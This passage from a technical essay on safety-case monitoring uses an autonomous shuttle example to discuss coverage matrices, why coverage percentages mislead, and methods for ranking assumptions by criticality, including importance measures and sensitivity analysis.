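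Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's example is the nearest thing to a published matrix that includes real monitoring requirements. For the object detector of an autonomous vehicle, they list nine items of evidence to monitor. Four come from records that people keep of vehicle changes, software bugs, incidents and camera maintenance. The rest come from the vehicles themselves, such as the running software version and whether the lidar is providing output. Some triggers are numerical limits, such as more than six months since the last camera calibration, and three are notifications that something has happened.

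Notifications take little effort, but if the estates office forgets to send one, the shuttle's developers see exactly what they would see if no crossing had moved. Each of these monitors therefore needs someone responsible for checking that notices still arrive. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy want a named organisation to collect the monitoring data, and warn that for road vehicles the information may be spread among fleet owners, servicing centres, manufacturers and individual owners.

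Each row of their table starts from a piece of evidence that somebody has already thought of, so no row can be empty. The table is a good list of monitors, but it doesn't show which claims have none. The example is simplified, and the accompanying argument fragment has ten claims and a handful of challenges. A complete matrix for a system in service is hard to find in public.

### Tool support

AdvoCATE, NASA's software for building safety cases, can keep the links between an argument and its field metrics up to date. Denney and Pai are building a framework into it in which the matrix corresponds to what they call the safety measurement basis, the whole set of indicators, metrics and measures together with their links to the safety case. The current version is preliminary. It can link an indicator to a claim, an assumption, or an event or barrier in the safety architecture.

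The safety architecture is a model of how accidents happen and what prevents them. Engineers draw it as bow tie diagrams, in which initiating events on the left lead to a hazard in the middle and then to harm on the right. Barriers along the way reduce the chance that one event leads to the next. For the shuttle, an initiating event might be a pedestrian stepping into the road, and the barriers would include detection and braking.

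The links to events and barriers let an operator estimate how much a failure matters, as Denney and Pai did for the taxiing aircraft. An indicator for A1 would fit this model well, because more pedestrians mean more chances for somebody to step out. But some argument elements have no obvious place in a bow tie. The assumption that the test images represent the route (A2) is about the quality of the evidence, so the measurement basis would link it only to the argument.

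AdvoCATE imports data from simulations or external sensors, calculates the metrics, and shows the indicators in a live table next to the parts of the safety case they concern. An indicator is green when its threshold condition holds and red when it does not. The table is convenient for operators, but each row is an indicator, so an element of the safety case without an indicator has no row. If the shuttle's developers entered their current indicators, the table could be entirely green even though nobody monitored A1, A4, A5 or D2. An auditor would need a separate list of every claim and assumption to find the gaps.

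A second tool, Wei and colleagues' Assurance Case Management Environment (ACME), puts the checks inside the argument. Engineers can attach a rule to the document or data behind a piece of evidence, an assumption or a context note, and then run all the rules together. The researchers tested it on a safety case for an autonomous underwater vehicle, using simulated data because the vehicle was not yet ready for operational trials. Every 50 milliseconds, the software checked that each reading about nearby obstacles was within its valid range. A reading outside the range made the corresponding part of the safety case invalid.

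The published rule directly tests the claim that readings stay in range, but it is only a weak proxy for the broader claim that the sensors are reliable, since a faulty sensor can produce a plausible wrong number. The rule would also keep passing if no sensor ever sent any data, because the software sets every distance and speed to zero before the vehicle starts, zero is within all the valid ranges, and the rule does not check the time stamp. For every metric in a matrix, the auditor should ask what value the operator would see if the data stopped arriving.

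### The consistency condition

Denney and Pai also want a formal way to state that a measurement basis matches its argument. They define two mappings. F takes an argument and extracts its indicators. G takes a measurement basis and embeds it in a skeleton argument, which works backwards from each possible harm. The harm is acceptably unlikely if its causes are under control, and the causes are under control if the barriers work and each initiating event is as rare as the developers assumed. Denney and Pai then require:

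F;G ≤ I and G;F = I

The semicolon means "apply the mapping on the left first", and I is the mapping that changes nothing. The sign ≤ compares arguments by refinement, so the larger argument contains the reasoning of the smaller one and possibly more. For any argument *a* and any measurement basis *s*, the two conditions become:

G(F(*a*)) ≤ *a* and F(G(*s*)) = *s*

If someone extracts the indicators from an argument and builds a skeleton argument around them, the original argument must contain all the reasoning in that skeleton. Extracting the indicators from a skeleton argument must also return the same set it was built around.

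Denney and Pai say the inequality guarantees that the argument contains the necessary rationale for its indicators. This seems right, provided the indicators in use are the ones that F extracts. They also say the equation guarantees that the measurement basis represents every quantifiable part of the argument, but as stated it does not.

A simplified model shows why. In it, an argument is a set of claims, some of which have an indicator, and a measurement basis is a set of indicators that each name a claim. F collects the indicators, and G writes out each named claim with its indicator. Applying F and then G to the shuttle's argument returns the part of the argument that has indicators, so the inequality holds. Applying G and then F to any set of indicators returns the same set, so the equation holds too. Both conditions still hold if the developers delete the indicator for C4, even though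 the claim is still quantifiable (it contains a number, ten seconds) and no indicator represents it.

The equation starts from the indicators, so it ensures that each one has a place in some argument, which corresponds to reading down the columns of the matrix. The guarantee in Denney and Pai's explanation corresponds to reading along the rows, which requires starting from the argument.

The gap looks repairable. F could return an indicator for every quantifiable claim, whether or not the developers had written one, and the operator's measurement basis would have to equal F(*a*). The comparison is needed because the two conditions apply to F and G in general, not to an operator's particular argument and indicators. With this change, deleting the indicator for C4 would produce a visible mismatch. Denney and Pai outline their account briefly, so they may already intend F to work this way.

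Even a repaired condition would cover only content that can be quantified. C4 and A4 are easy to express as numbers, but whether the test images represent the route is much harder to quantify. The vehicle argument in Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's example includes a claim that the development process was good enough to keep hazardous errors out of the detector. No threshold captures that claim, although a bug report could undermine it. For now, the condition also leaves out changes to the safety architecture, such as replacing a barrier.

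The condition also does not test whether a metric is good. The shuttle's developers could link M2 to A3, give it a threshold and meet every formal requirement, even though M2 cannot reveal fog that blinds both sensors.

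## What coverage means and why a percentage misleads

Coverage is the extent to which people would notice if the important elements of a safety argument failed. The easiest way to quantify it is to count the rows of the matrix that have a mark. Seven of the shuttle's eleven rows have one, which gives a score of 64%, but a mark does not guarantee that people would be warned of a failure.

### Three meanings of coverage

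Someone who says that a metric covers an element could mean any of three things:

- **Presence:** someone collects a metric that bears on the element.
- **Detection:** the metric would cross its threshold if the element failed.
- **Timeliness:** the warning would come early enough for people to prevent harm.

A3, the assumption that misses are independent, has an indicator, M2, but M2 can fail to detect when the assumption is false. In the earlier fog example, M2 would fall from 2 disagreements per 1,000 pedestrians to 1.8 while joint misses rose a hundredfold. The threshold is 2.2, so the metric would seem to the developers to have improved.

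Timeliness depends partly on how often people check the indicator. If a fault makes the camera miss one pedestrian in ten, the sensors will disagree about 500 times a day instead of 10, and M2 can easily detect that change. But if the developers check the count only every forty days, the period needed to detect small shifts, the shuttle could run with the fault for nearly that long. Even if the two sensors' misses stay independent, both would miss the same pedestrian about once every two days, or about twenty people in forty days. A daily check for large jumps would reveal the fault on the first day, and the developers could keep the forty-day check for small shifts.

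A warning is also useless if people disable it or ignore it. Leveson describes the 1984 release of toxic gas from a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, one of the worst industrial accidents in history. When staff turned off the refrigeration unit meant to keep the chemical at a safe temperature, probably to save money, they also raised the threshold of the high-temperature alarm, which removed the chance of an early warning. An audit two years before the accident had found many of the safety devices inoperable or inadequate, and the owner, Union Carbide, did not make sure anyone fixed them. The row count would not have changed when the threshold moved, because the tank still had a temperature metric and an alarm.

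### Coverage goals and challenges

Ratiu and colleagues divide sufficient coverage into three goals. For each goal, they write a "challenge claim", a statement that would undermine the goal if true.

| Goal | Challenge claim | The shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Lagging indicators capture every loss, incident and near miss at the level of the whole system (1.1.1.1) | Indicators catch only some violations of their claims, so unacceptably many could go unseen (CC2) | M1 leaves out falls on board |
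| Leading indicators predict losses early enough for people to react (1.1.1.2) | Nobody can guarantee in advance that the chosen indicators predict well enough (CC3) | M2 is the main early sign, and fog defeats it |
| Indicators cover all the important parts of the argument (1.1.1.3) | The safety case is too big to cover every branch (CC4) | A1, A4, A5 and D2 have no metric |

Counting rows addresses only the third goal, and only in part, because it does not distinguish important rows from unimportant ones. A developer could fill every row and still have no answer to CC2 or CC3. Ratiu and colleagues direct CC2 at lagging indicators, but M2 shows that the same problem affects leading ones.

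CC1 is the broader claim that the system is so complex, and its surroundings so changeable, that no set of indicators can adequately detect when the safety case stops being valid. Taken literally, it would mean that no monitoring programme could be adequate. It's a good reason to distrust claims of complete coverage, but not much of a reason to stop monitoring. The only practical answer is to watch how the indicators perform in service, and Ratiu and colleagues propose a further set of indicators for that purpose.

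They also doubt that a warning will leave enough time. Analyzing a leading indicator's violation may take too long for teams to respond before a loss (CC5), and the response may be late or ineffective (CC9). The time available depends on the size of the fleet. If a fault causes one injury per 1,000 shuttle-days and the developers need thirty days to fix it, a single shuttle will probably hurt nobody in the meantime, but a fleet of 200 would injure about six people. The larger fleet would collect data faster and reach the threshold sooner, but the developers would not fix the software any faster.

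### One matrix, several scores

The shuttle's score depends on what the auditor counts:

| What the auditor counts | Number | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with a metric | 4 of 4 | 100% |
| Defeaters with a metric | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| Assumptions with a metric | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| All elements with a metric | 7 of 11 | 64% |
| All elements with a metric and a threshold | 4 of 11 | 36% |
| All elements with a direct test | 1 of 11 | 9% |

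All six figures are correct. The developers could truthfully tell the university that every claim in the safety case has a metric, even though nobody would notice if the map went out of date.

The score also depends on how the developers divide the argument. A2, the assumption that the test images represent the route, has a metric. If the developers split it into one assumption about the crossings in the images and another about the pedestrians, and link M2 to both, the score for assumptions rises from 40% to 50%, although they would not be monitoring anything new. Merging A1 and A5, which have no metric, into a single assumption that the surroundings have not changed would also raise the score to 50%. Developers can also change the score without meaning to. For the power supply in Wei and colleagues' experiment, sixty monitored elements would have scored from 55% to 61%, depending on which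 engineer wrote the argument.

Counting also gives every element equal weight. If nine of a safety case's ten assumptions each carry 1% of the risk and the tenth carries 91%, monitoring only the nine gives 90% coverage by count but 9% by risk. A team that starts with whatever is easiest to measure could well end up monitoring those nine. In the shuttle's argument, A3 is very important and hard to monitor.

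Finally, a percentage leaves out anything nobody wrote down. If the shuttle's developers had never thought of D2, the possibility that standing passengers fall, the overall score would be 7 out of 10, or 70%. If they had also overlooked A1, A4 and A5, it would be 100%. This is probably the most serious problem with using a percentage as a target, because developers can meet the target by searching less carefully for assumptions.

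### Diagnostic coverage

Engineers who build electronic safety systems already use a coverage ratio that takes account of how much each failure matters. It comes from IEC 61508, an international standard for such systems. According to Schneider Electric's *diagnostic coverage*, a glossary entry that quotes the standard, it is the fractional decrease in the probability of dangerous hardware failures that results from automatic diagnostic tests. SICK's *Diagnostic coverage*, from another manufacturer's glossary, expresses it as a ratio of failure rates:

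DC = λDD / λD

Here λD is the rate of all dangerous failures and λDD is the rate of those that the tests detect. The rate of undetected dangerous failures is λD × (1 − DC). Annex C in Part 6 of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) gives a worked example.

Suppose the shuttle's brake controller can fail dangerously in ten ways. Nine of them each happen once per 100 million hours, and the tenth happens 91 times per 100 million hours. Tests that detect only the first nine have a diagnostic coverage of 9%, although they catch nine of the ten failure modes. Splitting one failure mode into two does not change the result, because the two new rates add up to the old one. The ratio counts only failures that the tests detect, so a test that would miss a failure adds nothing to λDD.

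This looks like the right model for a safety argument, but it needs a failure rate for every element. Manufacturers can estimate how often a component fails from its past record, but nobody has a comparable rate for how often universities move crossings. Leveson argues that many of the errors behind accidents are not random, so no probability describes them. She also gives an example of how wrong an estimate for new technology can be. Boeing assumed that a type of battery event on its 787 aircraft would occur once in 10 million flight hours, but it occurred twice in the first 52,000, about 385 times the assumed rate.

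An error of this size would make a risk-weighted score badly wrong. In the example with ten assumptions, a team that monitored only the largest would report 91% coverage. If one of the other nine were 385 times as risky as the team had estimated, the true figure would be about 19%. A plain count has a similar problem, because it gives every element the same weight, which is almost certainly wrong too. Rough weights seem better than equal ones, provided the team reports how uncertain the weights are.

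### Code coverage

Code coverage is the share of a program that its tests run. Statement coverage counts executable statements, and branch coverage (also called decision coverage) counts the outcomes of each decision. Both measure only what the tests run, so a faulty line counts as covered even if no test checks whether its result is right.

Researchers have studied whether code coverage predicts how many faults the tests will catch. They often use mutation testing, in which a tool makes small changes to the program, called mutants, and researchers count how many make a test fail.

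Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, drew 31,000 random test suites from the existing tests of five Java systems. When they ignored suite size, coverage correlated strongly with the share of mutants caught, at 0.79 to 0.95 on a scale where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly. But larger suites run more code and also catch more faults. When they compared only suites of the same size, the correlation for one system, Joda Time, fell from at least 0.80 to roughly zero. For another, Apache POI, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. They concluded that coverage helps identify under-tested parts of a program but should not be a quality target.

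At the same conference, *Code Coverage for Suite Evaluation by Developers* (Gopinath, Jensen and Groce, 2014) reported that statement coverage was generally the best predictor of how many mutants a suite would catch. The study compared 250 projects with each other, because a developer usually has one suite and wants to know whether it needs more work. An auditor is in a similar position, with one safety case and one set of metrics. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) describes the correlation across those projects as strong and notes that adding suite size to the statistical model did not improve it.

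Chen and colleagues, including Holmes and Gopinath, argue that comparing random suites of equal size is flawed. Coverage and the number of tests rise together, so holding one fixed necessarily weakens the other's correlation with fault detection. Developers also do not aim for a set number of tests. A further objection is that a correlation with a yes-or-no outcome cannot reach 1. If 90% of suites find a particular fault, for example, the maximum is 0.58. This objection applies mainly to a later study of real faults, because Inozemtseva and Holmes measured the share of mutants caught, which is not a yes-or-no outcome.

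Chen and colleagues then ran their own comparison on 231 real faults. They built test suites one test at a time, adding a test only if it increased coverage. These suites were more likely to find the fault than random suites of the same size. But when they took suites that had found a fault and removed tests while keeping full coverage, many of the reduced suites no longer found it. Coverage was useful for choosing which test to add next, but even full coverage was poor evidence that the testing was sufficient.

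The evidence linking coverage to defects in actual products is weaker still. *On the Relation Between Unit Testing and Code Quality* (2019) reports that, across 680 data points, statement coverage explained 2.9% of the variation in defects and branch coverage 3.6%. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) summarises a study by Kochhar and colleagues that found no significant correlation between a project's coverage and its number of bugs after release. Teams may test their most error-prone code most heavily, which would hide some of the benefit of testing, but a manager still could not use the percentage to predict how many bugs customers would find.

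Coverage can be a poor guide to how well tests find bugs when the tests are written from faulty code, a problem that applies directly to audits. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026), a recent replication, examined about 101,000 tests that 11 language models wrote for 318 Java methods with known bugs. When the models worked from the corrected code, those whose tests had higher branch coverage also found more bugs, with a correlation of 0.86 across 13 model settings. When they worked from the buggy code, the correlation was weak. In one case, a model read a faulty text-comparison function and wrote a test that required the wrong answer.

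Metrics derived from a flawed safety argument can have the same flaw. M1, for example, leaves out falls on board because the developers were thinking of people outside the shuttle. Code coverage is measured against the program itself, so nobody can raise the score by forgetting that a line exists. If even that percentage is weak evidence, an auditor should expect less from one based on whatever the developers remembered to write in a safety argument.

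### What to report with a percentage

A percentage is still useful for exposing neglect, so a low score is more informative than a high one. Coverage was 100% for the shuttle's claims but 40% for its assumptions, which shows where the developers paid least attention. Inozemtseva and Holmes, who oppose coverage targets, accept that low coverage may indicate inadequate tests.

A percentage can also show a trend. If the control room stopped sharing its call log, the shuttle's overall score would fall from 64% to 55%. Losing M2 instead, which four elements share, would cut it to 27%. A manager who sees only a monthly figure would know to ask what had happened. Software companies routinely use coverage as this kind of prompt. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* cites an account of how Google computes code coverage continuously and shows it to developers as they work.

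But a trend in the score is meaningful only if the list of elements stays the same. If the developers added an assumption about unforecast snow and had no metric for it, the score would fall to 58% even though the monitoring had not changed and the safety case had improved. They should report scores for both the old and new lists, so that nobody has a reason to leave out a new assumption.

An auditor who reports a percentage should also give:

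- the raw counts and the version of the argument they come from
- separate figures for claims, assumptions and defeaters
- the number of direct tests, partial tests and proxies, and how many have a threshold
- the name of every element without a metric, and the reason
- a figure weighted by risk, with a range, if anyone has estimated the weights
- the expected delay before each warning, and the time people need to respond

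For the shuttle, most of this fits in a few lines. Seven of the eleven elements have a metric (one direct test, two partial tests and four proxies), and four of those seven have a threshold. Nobody monitors pedestrian numbers, brake inspections, map changes or falls on board. The list of gaps is the most useful part, because the university can judge whether they are acceptable without knowing the scoring method.

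### Leveson's properties of a good indicator set

Leveson offers a different test, a list of seven non-numerical properties that a set of leading indicators, and the process that produces it, should aim for.

| Property | Meaning | The shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | The team has identified every critical assumption whose failure could lead to an accident | The matrix cannot show this |
| Consistent | The team has found and dealt with contradictions between assumptions | A braking limit that protects standing passengers (D2) could conflict with the stopping distance in C3 |
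| Effective | The indicators suit the assumptions and evaluate risk accurately | M2 fails for A3, because fog makes it look better |
| Traceable | Each indicator, and the action attached to it, responds to at least one assumption | M1 to M4 link to the argument, but nobody has recorded what to do about a violation |
| Minimal | There are no unnecessary assumptions, checks or actions | M5, on-time arrivals, has no safety role |
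| Continually improving | The team updates the programme in response to how well it works | Only experience in service can show this |
| Unbiased | The process limits common biases in judging risk | The developers chose M2's threshold using their own assumed miss rates |

A coverage percentage misses some problems, such as collecting too many metrics. Leveson notes that NASA was collecting 600 metrics a month on the Space Shuttle programme just before the loss of Columbia, and that none of them helped to predict the accident or showed that the programme was becoming riskier. Traceability also extends to actions. The shuttle service's table of links records a source, an owner and a threshold for each metric, but not a response, so the operators could see a metric cross its threshold without knowing whether to stop the service.

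Completeness and minimality conflict. Leveson accepts that a complete set may be very large, and says the programme then needs a way to decide what to check, how and when. She considers bias perhaps the hardest problem to remove. People give more weight to information that supports their views, and often stop looking once they have found one possible cause. Her remedies include following a structured method and analysing the worst case, so that people do not concentrate on likely but minor events.

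The properties are harder to manipulate than a percentage, since splitting an assumption in two does not make a set of indicators more complete or effective. But they have no cut-off, so two auditors could disagree about whether the same indicators are good enough. Traceability and minimality are the easiest to check, because an auditor only has to look for metrics without a claim or a response. Completeness is the hardest, because an assumption that the developers never thought of has no row in the table.

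## Ranking hundreds of assumptions by criticality

The more thoroughly an auditor searches a safety argument for assumptions, the more they find, until there are too many to monitor. Collecting more data does not help by itself, as NASA's 600 Shuttle metrics a month showed. After the loss of Columbia, NASA set up the Independent Technical Authority, an oversight programme meant to keep decisions about technical standards separate from cost and schedule. Leveson and her colleagues analysed its design and found 250 potential risks. Most did not need continual checking, because NASA could prevent them or prepare a response in advance.

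One risk was that reviews would take so long that engineers would start to work around them. A metric made sense for this risk because someone could record how long each review took and investigate if the time increased. Leveson thinks 250 risks is not a large number next to 600 metrics a month, but the two are hard to compare. A team still had to examine all 250 risks to find the few that deserved a metric.

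Examining them meant judging their criticality, which is how much the top claim depends on an element, together with how plausibly the element could fail. Methods for judging criticality range from yes-or-no questions to probability calculations.

### Assumption-based planning

*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method that RAND developed for the US Army's long-range planning. Planners list a plan's assumptions and keep the important ones, meaning those whose failure would force significant changes to the plan. The assumption that the Army would have allies was not important, because its plan would have been the same if it fought alone, even though it had spent a great deal preparing to fight alongside them. The assumption that its long-range weapons would be effective was important, because the plan would not work without them. In a later book of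 the same title, Dewar calls important assumptions "load-bearing". He writes that any significant plan contains dozens or hundreds of assumptions, and that most of them are either not load-bearing or not vulnerable.

An assumption is vulnerable if some plausible event could make it false during the period the plan covers. The period matters because most assumptions fail eventually. Leveson gives an example from TCAS, the system that warns pilots when another aircraft is too close. Its designers assumed that air traffic might reach 24 aircraft within five nautical miles by 1990, and that this would be the maximum for the next 20 years. Anyone who planned to use TCAS after 2010 had to treat that assumption as vulnerable.

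RAND found 23 assumptions in the Army's plan. To find the vulnerable ones, it asked 16 experts to imagine that they had been asleep for 30 years and could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before deciding what the Army should do. Their questions showed which changes they thought possible. RAND then matched these changes to the assumptions and chose four assumptions for detailed study.

For each vulnerable assumption, planners define a signpost, which is an event or threshold that clearly shows the assumption becoming more or less secure. They also choose shaping actions to help keep the assumption true and hedging actions to prepare for its failure. In Dewar's example of a dinner date, taking an unreliable car to the garage beforehand is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's car is a hedging action. For A4, the assumption that technicians inspect the shuttle's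 brakes on schedule, a signpost might be a growing backlog in the workshop. The developers could program the shuttle not to start when an inspection is overdue (shaping), and the university could keep a minibus on standby (hedging).

Dewar and colleagues also say that planners can wait to act if the signpost will give them enough warning, or if they could act quickly once the assumption failed. Otherwise they should consider acting now. The estates office plans a new crossing weeks ahead and the developers can update the map in days, so the developers can wait for a notice before acting on A5. Fog can form overnight, and making the sensors work in fog could take months, so the developers need to decide before launch what the shuttle will do in fog.

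Dewar and colleagues consider 2,000 assumptions "clearly too many". If the list is too long, they would first tighten the definition of importance and then, if necessary, drop the assumptions with the lowest risk, which they define roughly as importance multiplied by probability. But they advise planners to cut the list only in extreme circumstances and with the agreement of the organisation's leaders. They give the disappearance of the Soviet threat in Europe as an example of a real event that planners might have cut as too unlikely.

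### Leveson's yes-or-no question

Leveson's version drops the probability. For each assumption, the team asks whether it could fail during the system's lifetime and answers either "possible" or "impossible". If failure is possible, the team must consider monitoring the assumption, but need not add an expensive safeguard. Leveson allows the team to treat some events as impossible in practice, such as a meteorite hitting an aircraft.

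The team then ranks the indicators by the severity of the hazards they relate to. For each one, it records the assumption, how and when to check it, and what to do if it is false. If a process keeps the assumption true, an occasional check that people still follow the process may be enough. For A4, an auditor could check once a month that the workshop's booking system still schedules inspections.

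Severity separates safety-critical assumptions from the rest well, but it does not rank the critical ones. In the worst case, a failure of any of the shuttle's five assumptions could contribute to a pedestrian's death, so all five would tie. A safety case with hundreds of elements and one top claim about injuries would have many more ties.

### Position in the argument

One way to break ties is to look at where each assumption sits in the argument. An assumption is a single support if the top claim would fail when that assumption alone is false. For any other assumption, the auditor asks what else would have to fail at the same time. Engineers call the combinations of failures that are just sufficient to cause the harm minimal cut sets. Without needing probabilities, the auditor can rank assumptions in one-member sets first, then those in two-member sets, and so on.

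For the shuttle, A4 is a single support if the shuttle has no second way to stop. The camera and the lidar back each other up, so losing one does not by itself cause a collision.

In a GSN argument, a claim usually needs every sub-claim beneath it, so in the diagram almost every assumption is a single point of failure. A false assumption always leaves a gap in the argument but may not lead to an injury, so the auditor also has to consider its effects on the road.

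An assumption can also be a single support without being about any one component. The camera and lidar back each other up only if they miss pedestrians independently, which is assumption A3. If A3 is false, that backup is largely lost, so A3 should rank above any assumption about either sensor alone.

Ranking by position can make backups look less important than they are, because a failed backup often goes unnoticed. Leveson describes the collision of two aircraft over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. The designers of the collision warning system, TCAS, had assumed that two controllers would be on duty, that pilots would obey TCAS if it conflicted with a controller, and that airlines would train them to do so. The control centre had been breaking the first assumption at night for a while, and the airline had not provided the training for a long time. Nobody had checked whether pilots obeyed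 TCAS in a conflict. Each assumption would have ranked low because others backed it up, even though little of that backup remained by the night of the collision.

### Importance measures

Engineers who can estimate probabilities often draw a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to a harmful event, and calculate how much each failure matters. In a simplified version of the shuttle's argument, the top claim fails if the brake assumption fails, or if the camera and lidar assumptions both fail. Suppose the brake assumption has a 0.01 probability of failing in a year, each sensor assumption has a 0.1 probability, and the failures are independent. The probability that both sensor assumptions fail is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The probability that the top claim fails is 0.01 + 0.01 − 0.0001 = 0.0199, where subtracting 0.0001 avoids double-counting the years in which all three assumptions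 fail.

An element's Birnbaum importance is the probability that the top claim fails if the element has failed, minus the probability that the top claim fails if the element holds. For the brakes, this is 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. For the camera assumption, it is 0.109 − 0.01 = 0.099.

Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of the total probability that comes from combinations containing the element. For both the brakes and the camera, this is 0.01 / 0.0199, or about 0.50.

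| Assumption | Probability of failure | Birnbaum | Fussell-Vesely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Camera | 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.50 |
| Lidar | 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.50 |

The measures differ because Birnbaum importance leaves out how likely the element itself is to fail. The camera assumption is ten times as likely to fail as the brake assumption, but its failure has a tenth of the effect, so the two contribute equally to the present risk. Multiplying each Birnbaum figure by the probability of failure gives 0.0099 for both.

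Fussell-Vesely importance is a good guide to which part of the system to improve, because it shows where the risk comes from if the estimates are right. Birnbaum importance is better for choosing what to monitor, because monitoring is largely a way to find out whether the estimates are wrong. If the true probability for the brakes were 0.1 instead of 0.01, the total would rise from 0.0199 to 0.109. The camera assumption would have to fail outright to have the same effect. An operator with only one metric should therefore use it to monitor the brakes, although Fussell-Vesely importance ranks the brakes and the camera equally.

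But an assumption that cannot realistically fail may also have a Birnbaum importance of 0.99, so the auditor has to screen for plausibility first. The ranking also changes when an assumption fails. Once the camera assumption has failed, the Birnbaum importance of the lidar assumption rises from 0.099 to 0.99, because the lidar no longer has a backup. An operator who discovers that the camera is faulty should immediately monitor the lidar more closely.

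These calculations omit common-cause failures, such as fog that blinds both sensors, unless the analyst adds them to the tree. Leveson and Thomas (2018) give another example, from an aircraft whose lithium-ion batteries malfunctioned in 2013. Valves were supposed to direct the smoke out of the aircraft, but the same malfunction shut down the unit that powered them.

### Sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis shows how far an estimate can be wrong before the system exceeds its safety limit. Jaradat and Punnekkat, in *Using Safety Contracts to Verify Design Assumptions During Runtime*, combine it with an importance measure to choose which components to monitor, since they consider it infeasible to monitor all of them. Their method has eight steps:

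1. Calculate the probability of the hazard from a fault tree.
2. Rank the components by importance.
3. Ask the system's engineers to revise the ranking.
4. Calculate the highest failure rate that each component could have, if the others stay as estimated, before the hazard exceeds its limit.
5. Record these maximum rates in "safety contracts".
6. Link each contract to the relevant part of the safety argument.
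7. Compare the failure rate observed in service with the maximum.
8. If a component exceeds its maximum, revisit the linked part of the argument.

The second step uses risk achievement worth, which is the probability of the hazard if the component has failed, divided by the hazard's current probability. In the simplified shuttle example, this ratio is about 50 for the brakes and 5.5 for the camera.

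They apply the method to a driverless factory vehicle with two lidars, where the hazard is that the vehicle stops detecting obstacles. The fault tree has eleven basic events. Three would each cause the hazard alone, and the other eight would cause it only in pairs, with one event from each lidar. The table shows four events and their shares of total risk, which are Fussell-Vesely figures calculated from Jaradat and Punnekkat's probabilities.

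| Event | Risk achievement worth | Share of total risk | Rate can rise by a factor of | Engineers' priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring fault between battery and control system | 13.6 million | 60% | 1.6 | None |
| Vehicle stuck on the wrong battery | 13.6 million | 36% | 2 | 3 |
| Control system fails | 13.6 million | 5% | 8.5 | 1 |
| One lidar fails | 26 | Under 0.01% | About 8,100 | 2 |

Risk achievement worth clearly separates the single supports from the pairs, but it gives all three single supports the same score. Sensitivity analysis distinguishes the three. The wiring fault has the smallest margin, so a modest error in its estimated rate would put the vehicle over its limit.

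The engineers' priorities follow neither measure. They put the control system first, although it has the widest margin of the three, and give the wiring no priority. Jaradat and Punnekkat say they assumed first place for the control system to keep the example clear, so the table illustrates the method but is not evidence that expert revision improves the ranking. The margins are also only illustrative, because Jaradat and Punnekkat compare the probability of failure over a year with a limit per hour.

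The lidar's margin is huge only when one failure rate changes at a time. If both lidars became less reliable together, as they might in a dusty factory, their failure rates could rise by a factor of only about 90 before the vehicle reached the same limit. That figure still assumes that the lidars fail independently. An auditor should also test the margins for groups of elements likely to get worse together.

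Field data can show that some of these estimates are wrong but can hardly ever confirm them. The maximum rate for the control system is 3.4 failures per trillion hours, and showing with even 70% confidence that the true rate is below this would take about 40 million vehicle-years without a failure. But a single failure would almost certainly show that the estimate was wrong. For such elements, the operator needs only a reliable way to notice the first failure, because tracking a rate would add nothing.

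Like diagnostic coverage, the method needs a failure rate for every element, so it could rank the shuttle's brakes and lidar but not an assumption such as A2.

### Residual doubts

Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's approach to safety cases, deals with doubts that have no failure rate. According to *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a completed case records the defeaters that the developers have answered. Some doubts remain afterward. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) explains that the approach judges a case from positive, negative and residual-doubt perspectives rather than reducing confidence to a single measurement.

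*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) summarises Bloomfield and Rushby's three categories of residual doubt and adds a fourth, contextual doubt. The shuttle has an example of each:

- **Deductiveness doubt** concerns the logic of the argument. Falls on board (D2) challenge the breakdown of C1 into sub-claims.
- **Evidential doubt** concerns the quality or quantity of the evidence. The test images might not represent the route (A2).
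- **Interior doubt** concerns reasoning that is logically valid but unsound in the context of use. Multiplying the two sensors' miss rates is correct arithmetic, but the answer is wrong in fog (A3).
- **Contextual doubt** concerns outside conditions that the developer does not control. The university could move a crossing (A5).

The categories are more useful for choosing a remedy than for ranking doubts, since a contextual doubt may be trivial or fatal. Developers can often reduce an evidential doubt before launch by running more tests, and they can resolve a deductiveness doubt by adding the missing claim, although the new claim may need its own metric. Neither remedy helps much with contextual doubt, because the environment can change after launch. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* names monitoring in operation as one way to manage doubts about the environment after deployment.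 An auditor with hundreds of doubts could therefore first check whether the contextual ones have live metrics, then ask why the developers had not resolved the others before launch.

### The dispute over likelihood

Leveson objects to using likelihood to decide what to monitor, for several reasons. There is very little scientific evidence that probabilistic risk assessments are accurate, and when different groups assessed the same system, their estimates differed widely. Analysts often leave out operator error, poor decisions and software faults because they cannot put a number on them. They also tend to estimate a hazard's likelihood before anyone has worked out how it could arise, and then drop the hazards that seem unlikely. Leveson has helped to investigate many accidents that arose from hazards dismissed in this way.

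She also lists accidents in systems whose calculated probability of an accident had been one in a billion or less, including Chernobyl, Fukushima and Deepwater Horizon. This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because she does not say whether the probabilities are per hour, per year or per lifetime. At one in a billion per flight hour, a fleet that flew 50 million hours a year should expect an accident about every 20 years. The list also leaves out systems whose estimates were right. Even so, systems with such low probabilities should rarely have accidents, and she lists seven by name and several aircraft.

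Bias also affects the estimates. People judge an event more likely if they can easily recall a similar one, and they may treat it as impossible if they cannot think of a cause. Leveson recommends working out how an assumption could fail before judging whether it will.

The main objection to her approach is that treating every plausible failure alike produces too long a list. In a safety case with 300 assumptions, perhaps 250 could fail during the system's lifetime, and asking only whether each one could fail would not show which to monitor first. Dewar and colleagues, whose planning method she adapted, resort to probability when the list is too long.

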